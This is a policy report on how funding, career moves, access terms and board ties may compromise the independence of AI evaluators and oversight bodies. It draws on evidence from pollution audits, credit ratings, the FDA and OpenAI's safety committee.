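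Public announcements show people moving in both directions. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. Geoffrey Irving came to the British institute from Google DeepMind, and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

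None of these moves is evidence of leniency. Kelly left shortly after a change of president, when many senior officials leave. The SEC evidence suggests checking whether people who came from developers assessed their former employer's models in their first few years as overseers. Appointment announcements don't show this, and they mostly cover senior people, whereas the patent study found favours among junior staff.

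Some widely discussed moves do not involve oversight bodies. Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group openly hostile to the people it tracks, lists Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of the AI data company Scale AI who now directs the Trump administration's AI policy. His job is political. It may affect the work of CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), but counting it as a move into CAISI would confuse industry influence on policy with industry influence on testing.

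Job restrictions vary between oversight bodies. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so section 207 applies to its staff. But the top salary on the general federal pay scale is $23,000 to $29,000 below the threshold for the one-year bar. A CAISI tester paid on that scale could join a developer and contact CAISI on the developer's behalf the next day about any matter the tester had not worked on or been responsible for.

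AISI's staff are civil servants, so under the UK's Business Appointment Rules their department can attach conditions or a waiting period to jobs they take within two years of leaving. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission. The EU's Staff Regulations require former officials to report new jobs for two years and generally bar senior ones from lobbying their old institution for one year. These rules do not cover private evaluators such as METR, which would also find it hard to impose its own cooling-off period because California law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining another employer.

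The pay-limit method will not work for AISI or METR because neither has a comparable legal limit. It also requires many salary records. Kalmenovitz and colleagues needed at least 1,000 yearly records within $100,000 of the limit, with at least 1% of them above it. Departures will also be few enough that chance can produce large swings in the count.

US financial rules require disclosures that AI oversight bodies could copy. Former SEC staff must file a notice when they intend to represent a client before the agency, and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that they filed 789 such notices over one five-year period. Kempf notes that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires disclosure when rating analysts move to firms they have rated. An AI oversight body could keep a register of its evaluators' previous employers, the companies they assessed, any evaluations they stepped aside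 from, and their next jobs.

Recusal records would provide the most useful early warning. A tester who withdraws from evaluating a developer to discuss a job there reveals the conflict while the evaluation is still under way. Such withdrawals show that the recusal rule is working. It would be more worrying if testers regularly joined developers they had just evaluated and none had ever withdrawn.

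## Do auditors become lenient when the audited company chooses and pays them?

Even a tester who has no plans to change jobs may want a developer's next contract. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors and can hire a different firm the following year. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting a serious fault, or attract new ones by being known as lenient.

An auditor gains financially from leniency if pV > qL, where V is the value of the client's future business, p is the extra chance of losing it after an honest but unwelcome report, q is the chance that somebody exposes a false clean report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose the client's future fees are worth $100,000, and an unwelcome report raises the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $50,000 on average. If exposure would cost $500,000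 but has a 5% chance of happening, a false report costs $25,000 on average, and a purely selfish auditor would file it. Many auditors are not purely selfish, so we need evidence to tell whether the arrangement corrupts them in practice.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence is a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the High Court, which introduced the scheme, limited each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the board to withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

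Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, but taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

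The researchers worked with the board to randomly select 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new scheme in the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The researchers assigned each plant in the scheme an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

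In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a positive score meant the auditor had reported more pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

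Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants outside the new scheme, without warning the auditors, which let the team measure misreporting under the old arrangement. In 29% of cases, auditors had falsely reported a plant's pollution as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would satisfy the rule without looking suspiciously good.

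Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which implies a rate of about 6%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both arrangements at once. The improvement held when each firm's conduct was compared across the two, so it did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

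The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the team introduced them together. Random assignment reduced p to nearly zero, repeat visits raised q, and better pay raised L by giving auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants kept choosing their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat visits.

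They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries. AI differs in an important way, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a measurement of sulphur dioxide, but evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is.

### Bond ratings and consulting fees

Credit ratings involve more judgement than pollution readings and are closer to an AI evaluator's work. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies Standard and Poor's (S&P), which charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974 and then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, so the researchers could use Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark.

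The study compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of 797 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Afterwards they rose, and the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect larger fees or because the bonds had lower credit quality. If S&P had simply adopted a more generous scale, its ratings of the other bonds should have risen too.

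S&P's higher ratings may have been right, since it may have been too harsh before. Duflo and colleagues describe two other studies that are relevant here. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency stood to lose more business.

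Auditors also face a conflict of interest when they sell consulting to the companies they audit. US companies began disclosing these fees in 2001, and two research teams soon reached different conclusions. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies buying relatively more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report earnings that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement. Both results suggest that the auditors let managers manipulate reported earnings.

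DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) instead examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Among financially distressed companies, they found no significant link between consulting fees and the auditor's willingness to give the warning. Their explanation was that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees, which means that qL, in the terms used above, was large.

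The two findings are compatible because a bankruptcy without a prior warning embarrasses the auditor publicly, whereas few outsiders notice a generous accrual. Officials who later moved to industry were likewise more lenient in less visible decisions. But the evidence for leniency is fragile. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the accruals result depended on how researchers measured accruals. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may also be growing or reorganising, which affects their accounts whatever the auditor does.

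Companies still pay their own auditors, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients and placed auditors under a new supervisory board. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen had also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### Signs that an outsider could measure

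The simplest measure of an auditor's dependence on a client is the share of its income that comes from that client. The international ethics code for accountants treats dependence as a threat when a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. That threshold would not work for AI, because almost every specialist evaluator funded by fees would exceed it. An evaluator that charged five developers equally, for example, would receive 20% of its fees from each.

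A low share can also mislead. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account. The share should therefore be calculated for the office or team that does the work as well as for the whole organisation.

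It is easy to find out who appoints the auditor, and this bears directly on p. But in Gujarat, every plant outside the new scheme chose its own auditor, and not all of those auditors lied. Company selection is therefore better treated as a standing risk than as a sign that a particular auditor has become lenient. A change in who chooses is more informative, for example if a developer starts choosing the auditor when a regulator used to.

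Contract renewals after critical reports come closest to measuring p. An observer could estimate p roughly by subtracting the renewal rate after critical reports from the rate after clean ones. If companies kept 90% of their auditors after a clean report and 50% after a critical one, the estimate would be 40 percentage points. But the threat of dismissal can influence auditors even if no company carries it out. Auditors who never criticise a client give it no reason to drop them, so a market with no dismissals could have either independent auditors or intimidated ones.

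The share of clean reports is a weak warning sign because the companies may have earned them, and it also appears late. The Gujarat data suggest checking whether results cluster just within a limit. Plants could also have produced that pattern by cleaning up just enough to comply, so it took repeat measurements to establish that auditors had invented readings.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Some of the best-known AI evaluators avoid fees from developers. METR relies on donations, and in 2024 it was awarded about $17 million by the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders organised by TED. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also started on philanthropic grants. An evaluator funded by donations has no developer fee to lose, but it could face a similar conflict if a donor has a large stake in a developer. It is therefore as important to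 check an evaluator's donors as its clients.

METR says it has worked with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and discloses that they have given it access to models and free tokens. Developers charge for using a model by the token, a unit of text, so free tokens are a payment in kind.

Anthropic pays another of its evaluators in cash. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the consulting company Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When Anthropic announced the deal, it acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

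Accenture would have commercial reasons not to damage Anthropic even if it did the evaluations for nothing, because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The fees alone seem to put little pressure on it. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

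Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test than the share of an evaluator's income that comes from the company. An evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not meet the operational requirement because it relies on Claude Code.

### Access as a second form of payment

METR depends on developers mostly for access and information. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic provided access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for 10 business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic therefore determined much of what METR could know. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues more generally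 that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

An evaluator can depend more on access to models than on money. An evaluator who loses a fee can look for another client or a grant, but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Claude model. In the inequality, V is then the value of future access, and that access may be most of what makes a frontier-model evaluator's work worth funding.

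Government institutes that test by voluntary agreement also depend on the developers they test. Taxpayers fund AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, so neither needs a developer's money, but both need developers to share models before release. A drug regulator may collect fees from drug companies, but it can keep a drug off the market, so a company that withheld its application to punish the regulator could not sell the drug. An AI developer can stop cooperating with a voluntary tester and still release its model. Governments can press developers in other ways, such as through their power as customers, so AISI and CAISI probably have more leverage than a non-profit does.

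An evaluator could make this dependence measurable by publishing, for every assessment, how many days of access it had, whether they came before release, which safeguards the developer switched off and how many staff it could interview. A sharp reduction in access after a critical report would be like an auditor losing a contract, and would be an early warning sign.

### Rules that would separate evaluators from developers

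Contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly private and made case by case. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets the minimum access, independence and transparency an outside evaluation needs. A voluntary standard helps an evaluator refuse bad terms, particularly if its competitors refuse them too.

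*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Under its proposals, companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions, and a supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would have to work under such rules and would also gain business from them.

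Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under such a mandate, a developer can't retaliate for a bad report by giving up audits, but if it chooses its auditor, it can still switch to a more lenient one.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals for "independent verification organisations" because developers would typically select and pay their certifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. Under these proposals, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, which compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain such bodies. Connecticut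 has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five, and their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Supporters reply that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private bodies to know the technology better and competition to keep them competent. They can also point out that a state-licensed certifier could lose its licence.

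The Gujarat experiment is evidence against relying on competition and licensing alone. The auditors there were licensed, but they competed on price and leniency, and the price fell below the cost of doing the work. The board could withdraw certificates but rarely had reliable evidence that a report was false. A licensing scheme for AI would need an equivalent of the repeat visits, with a second evaluator re-running a random sample of tests.

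AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the resulting damage from its own capital. This gives the assessor a large L, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer has little financial reason to distinguish an accident that would exhaust the policy from one a hundred times worse. Insurers also compete for customers, and they have hardly any past claims from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions unresolved requests from insurers about excluding AI risks from their cover, which suggests that some would rather not insure them.

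A pooled fund would come closest to the Gujarat scheme. In Gujarat, a central fund broke the link between a plant and its auditor because the researchers decided who audited whom. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Frontier Model Forum (2025) described outside assessments as a supplement to companies' internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". If developers jointly controlled the fund, an evaluator would not need to please any one of them but might still need to please them as a group.

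### METR's work on Anthropic

METR's terms for working with Anthropic changed considerably during 2026. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, published in September, METR drafted the summary without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. The next month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made small changes in response to its comments without altering their conclusions.

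By then, Anthropic had announced a new arrangement. Six METR employees moved into its offices with access similar to its own staff's, and the company gave up its veto over what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

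METR's largest investigation of Anthropic appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because AI that improves itself quickly could advance faster than efforts to make it safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the investigation, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR again took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

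METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

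According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Anthropic said its purpose was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

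METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could publish its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

A reader can therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but cannot check the reasoning. The public benchmark data alone do not firmly rule out an acceleration of 1.1 times, which would be minor, or one of 2.9 times, which would be alarming. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this kind of dependence in *Evidence about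 risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too young for people to base safety standards on opaque judgement.

On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

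The argument was partly about a figure very close to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

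This resembles the pollution readings just under the legal limit, except that here the outside evaluator drew attention to the problem. A single figure of 1.97 is also not evidence of manipulation, since some honest estimates will fall close to a threshold.

### Redactions and public disagreement as signs

The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed the whole text. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic removed a great deal in November, when METR had far more access and much more freedom to publish. Evaluators who see few secrets give a company little to redact, so deeper access will tend to produce more redactions even as oversight improves.

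A company can also leave evidence out of a report instead of blacking it out. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that outsiders could not see, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. For a separate review the next month, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version of another Anthropic report. These counts of zero and five do not show how much the withheld material mattered.

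There are also good reasons to keep some evidence secret. In a post summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency except for details that could help people misuse a model, such as data on biological weapons or working methods of defeating safeguards. Anthropic's reason is harder to assess because withholding research secrets may slow a dangerous race but also certainly protects the company's commercial lead.

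A more useful sign is what the evaluator may say about the redactions. METR was allowed to disclose that they existed, how important they were and what reason Anthropic gave. If a later METR report on a similar subject had no such statement, readers should ask whether METR had lost the right to make one. Redacted conclusions would be more worrying than redacted evidence. It also matters whether anyone outside the company with authority over it can read the full text. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then judge whether the deletions were justified.

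Public disagreement is better evidence of independence because the evaluator risks something by disagreeing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. The last point is hard to dispute, because an evaluator with no legal right of entry can work only as long as the company allows it.

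Gyges wrote before the November reports, however, and METR had already criticised Anthropic openly in May. METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This one renewal after a bad finding suggests that p was low, at least on that occasion.

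In both May and November, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or its reading of a threshold but still accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. The simplest explanation is that METR believed the risk was low, and in May it cited evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. But an evaluator worried about losing access might also make only criticisms that the company would tolerate, and the published text would look much the same.

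The stronger test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release or keep training, which could hurt Anthropic far more than an embarrassing correction. An observer could then compare the next agreement with the present one on how many METR staff can work in the building, what they can see, and whether they can publish without Anthropic's consent.

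## Do industry fees and members' financial ties sway regulators, expert panels and safety boards?

A drug company that wants to sell in the United States cannot replace the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the way companies can often replace an auditor they dislike. But drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work, and many of the outside experts who advise the agency have also worked for those companies. Research on both arrangements shows which financial ties are worth watching at the boards that oversee AI companies from inside or close to them.

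### How drug companies came to fund the FDA

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Companies and patients' groups wanted faster answers. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, describe the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act as a bargain in which companies would pay fees and the FDA would use the money to hire more staff and would work to deadlines.

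In 1997, Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promised to meet these targets for 90% of applications. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

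The FDA's dependence on industry fees has grown. Fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. In the mid-2020s, they funded about two-thirds of its work on human drugs and a little under half of its total budget, according to the agency's budget figures. The 2008 figure covers a narrower set of activities, so it is not strictly comparable with the later ones.

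A company now pays the FDA more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the agency approves the drug. The fee therefore gives a single company little leverage over the FDA.

The industry as a whole has more influence. The fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with industry before Congress renews it. The current programme runs until September 2027. Many reviewers' jobs depend on renewal, so the industry can bargain over how the agency works without asking for a favour on a particular drug.

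### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA approvals of new drugs bunched in the two months before these deadlines. About 14% of the drugs approved in those two months later received the FDA's most severe warning label or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

FDA economists pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). With so few cases, a handful of disputed warnings can change the result noticeably. The corrections reduced the ratio between the groups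 from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

The 2012 study covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A missed deadline is obvious at once and may soon lose the agency funding, whereas the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Their data on advisory committee meetings suggest that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks.

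FDA economists objected again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found more errors in the data and said that the study had left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Confounding could matter here because a drug with troubling side effects takes longer to assess, so its review may run up to the deadline even if the deadline has no effect on safety. The critics worked for the agency whose decisions were in question, but that doesn't make their objection wrong. The effect of deadlines on safety is probably best treated as plausible but unsettled.

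Even if Carpenter's results are right, they provide very little evidence about the effect of fees. Fees funded the FDA's reviews of drugs approved near a deadline and of those approved at other times, so comparing the two groups can only show an effect of timing. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 would not isolate the effect of fees either, because fees, extra staff and deadlines were all introduced together. Researchers would need a similar agency that had deadlines but was funded by taxes, or one that charged fees without committing to deadlines.

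The deadlines would also be hard to call capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, since patients wanted faster reviews too. The FDA case therefore gives no good reason to treat a rising fee share as a warning sign in itself. A better sign is a new condition that the payers attach to the money, especially a limit on how long reviewers can take.

AI evaluators face time limits even when nobody pays them, as METR did when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Shrinking test periods would be an early sign that developers are setting the terms of evaluation, though there are far too few models to repeat Carpenter's comparison.

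### Experts with ties to the companies

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult drug applications. It usually follows their advice, though it doesn't have to. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, reports that drugs with a larger share of favourable votes were more likely to be approved. When the FDA disagreed with a committee, it was usually more cautious than the committee.

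Many of these experts have worked for drug companies. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that in the mid-2000s the FDA regularly granted waivers for such ties when it judged an interest too small to affect the person's integrity, or the person's expertise valuable enough to outweigh the conflict. Studies of votes therefore mostly cover people whose ties the FDA had already considered tolerable, and may understate the effect of larger ties.

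*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues, several of them from the campaign group Public Citizen, examined 221 meetings of FDA advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members stepped aside. The relationship between ties and votes was weak. If the FDA had excluded everyone with a tie, most votes on specific drugs would have been less favourable to the drug, but the majority would have been the same every time.

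Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covered a much larger sample of 1,379 members, who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members who had ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03). The odds ratio was 4.97 (p = 0.005) for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for its competitors. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, these ratios would correspond to chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48).

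The study does not firmly establish that ties to several companies are safer than a tie to one, because chance could explain the difference between the estimates of 1.49 and 1.16. The result for advisory boards is much further from those two estimates.

The study also does not prove that the money changed anyone's vote. A company is likely to invite experts who already think well of its research, and these experts may have voted the same way without the invitation. A seat on the sponsor's advisory board is a useful predictor of votes either way, but making an expert resign from it would not help if the expert joined because they already liked the company's work.

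Lurie's weak result and Pham-Kanter's stronger one may be compatible. Grouping financial ties into broad categories can hide a large effect among a small group of members, much as averaging over all of an official's cases hid favours to one future employer. Lurie also asked whether the committee's decision would have changed, and one biased member is less likely to change the decision of a panel of 12 than that of a board of five.

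Panel members can also receive industry money after they vote. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, a *Science* investigation, the journalist Charles Piller (2018) examined 107 physicians who had voted on drugs that the FDA later approved. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in later payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or competing firms. Twenty-six received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

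These payments could be rewards, but companies and the FDA also seek out the same leading specialists. Piller did not compare the recipients with equally prominent physicians who had voted against the drugs, so the totals don't show that a favourable vote attracted money. Because the payments come after the vote, they are a late warning sign unless members have to disclose job negotiations while they are still voting.

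Disclosure rules can also miss money that goes to a member's organisation rather than to the member. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its committees, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies support. They set out to measure how common this funding is. Its prevalence would not show whether it affects votes, but it is still worth checking who funds an overseer's other organisations.

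In pharmaceuticals, the best-supported warning sign is an advisory role with the one company whose product is under review. Receiving payments only from that company also has some predictive value. There is little evidence that fee income alone predicts leniency, and payments made after a vote come too late to serve as a warning.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

This is awkward to apply to AI boards because everyone on a company's own board has a role with that company. The useful comparison is between members who have other reasons to please the company and members who don't.

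The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and the foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. A 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

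The committee was less independent at first. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member until September 2024, when the committee also gained the power to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would not sit on the company's board but could attend all its meetings, while the committee's other three members sat on both boards.

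The nonprofit's board, which still includes Altman, decides who sits on the committee. It also appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This gives it a great deal of formal power, but the two boards have nearly the same members, so directors who wanted to overrule the company would mostly be overruling themselves.

Delaware's attorney general tried to reduce the overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Ten months later, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director not on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano will attend the company's board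 meetings without a vote, which appears to meet the condition.

Christiano used to work at OpenAI and is still a senior adviser at CAISI, the US testing centre. He has agreed to recuse himself at CAISI from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but CAISI loses an experienced evaluator. An observer should check that the recusal stays in force while he holds both posts.

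Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, gives the most detailed account of the other directors' interests. Of the ten people who were directors before Christiano joined, it counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman holds investments in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

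Only one of the six, Adam D'Angelo, was on the safety committee when it had four members. He is chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. The drug studies are an imperfect guide to this kind of tie because they concerned experts who received money from a company, whereas a customer pays OpenAI and can usually buy from someone else. D'Angelo and Taylor might still want good terms or early access to models, and a delayed release could inconvenience their businesses.

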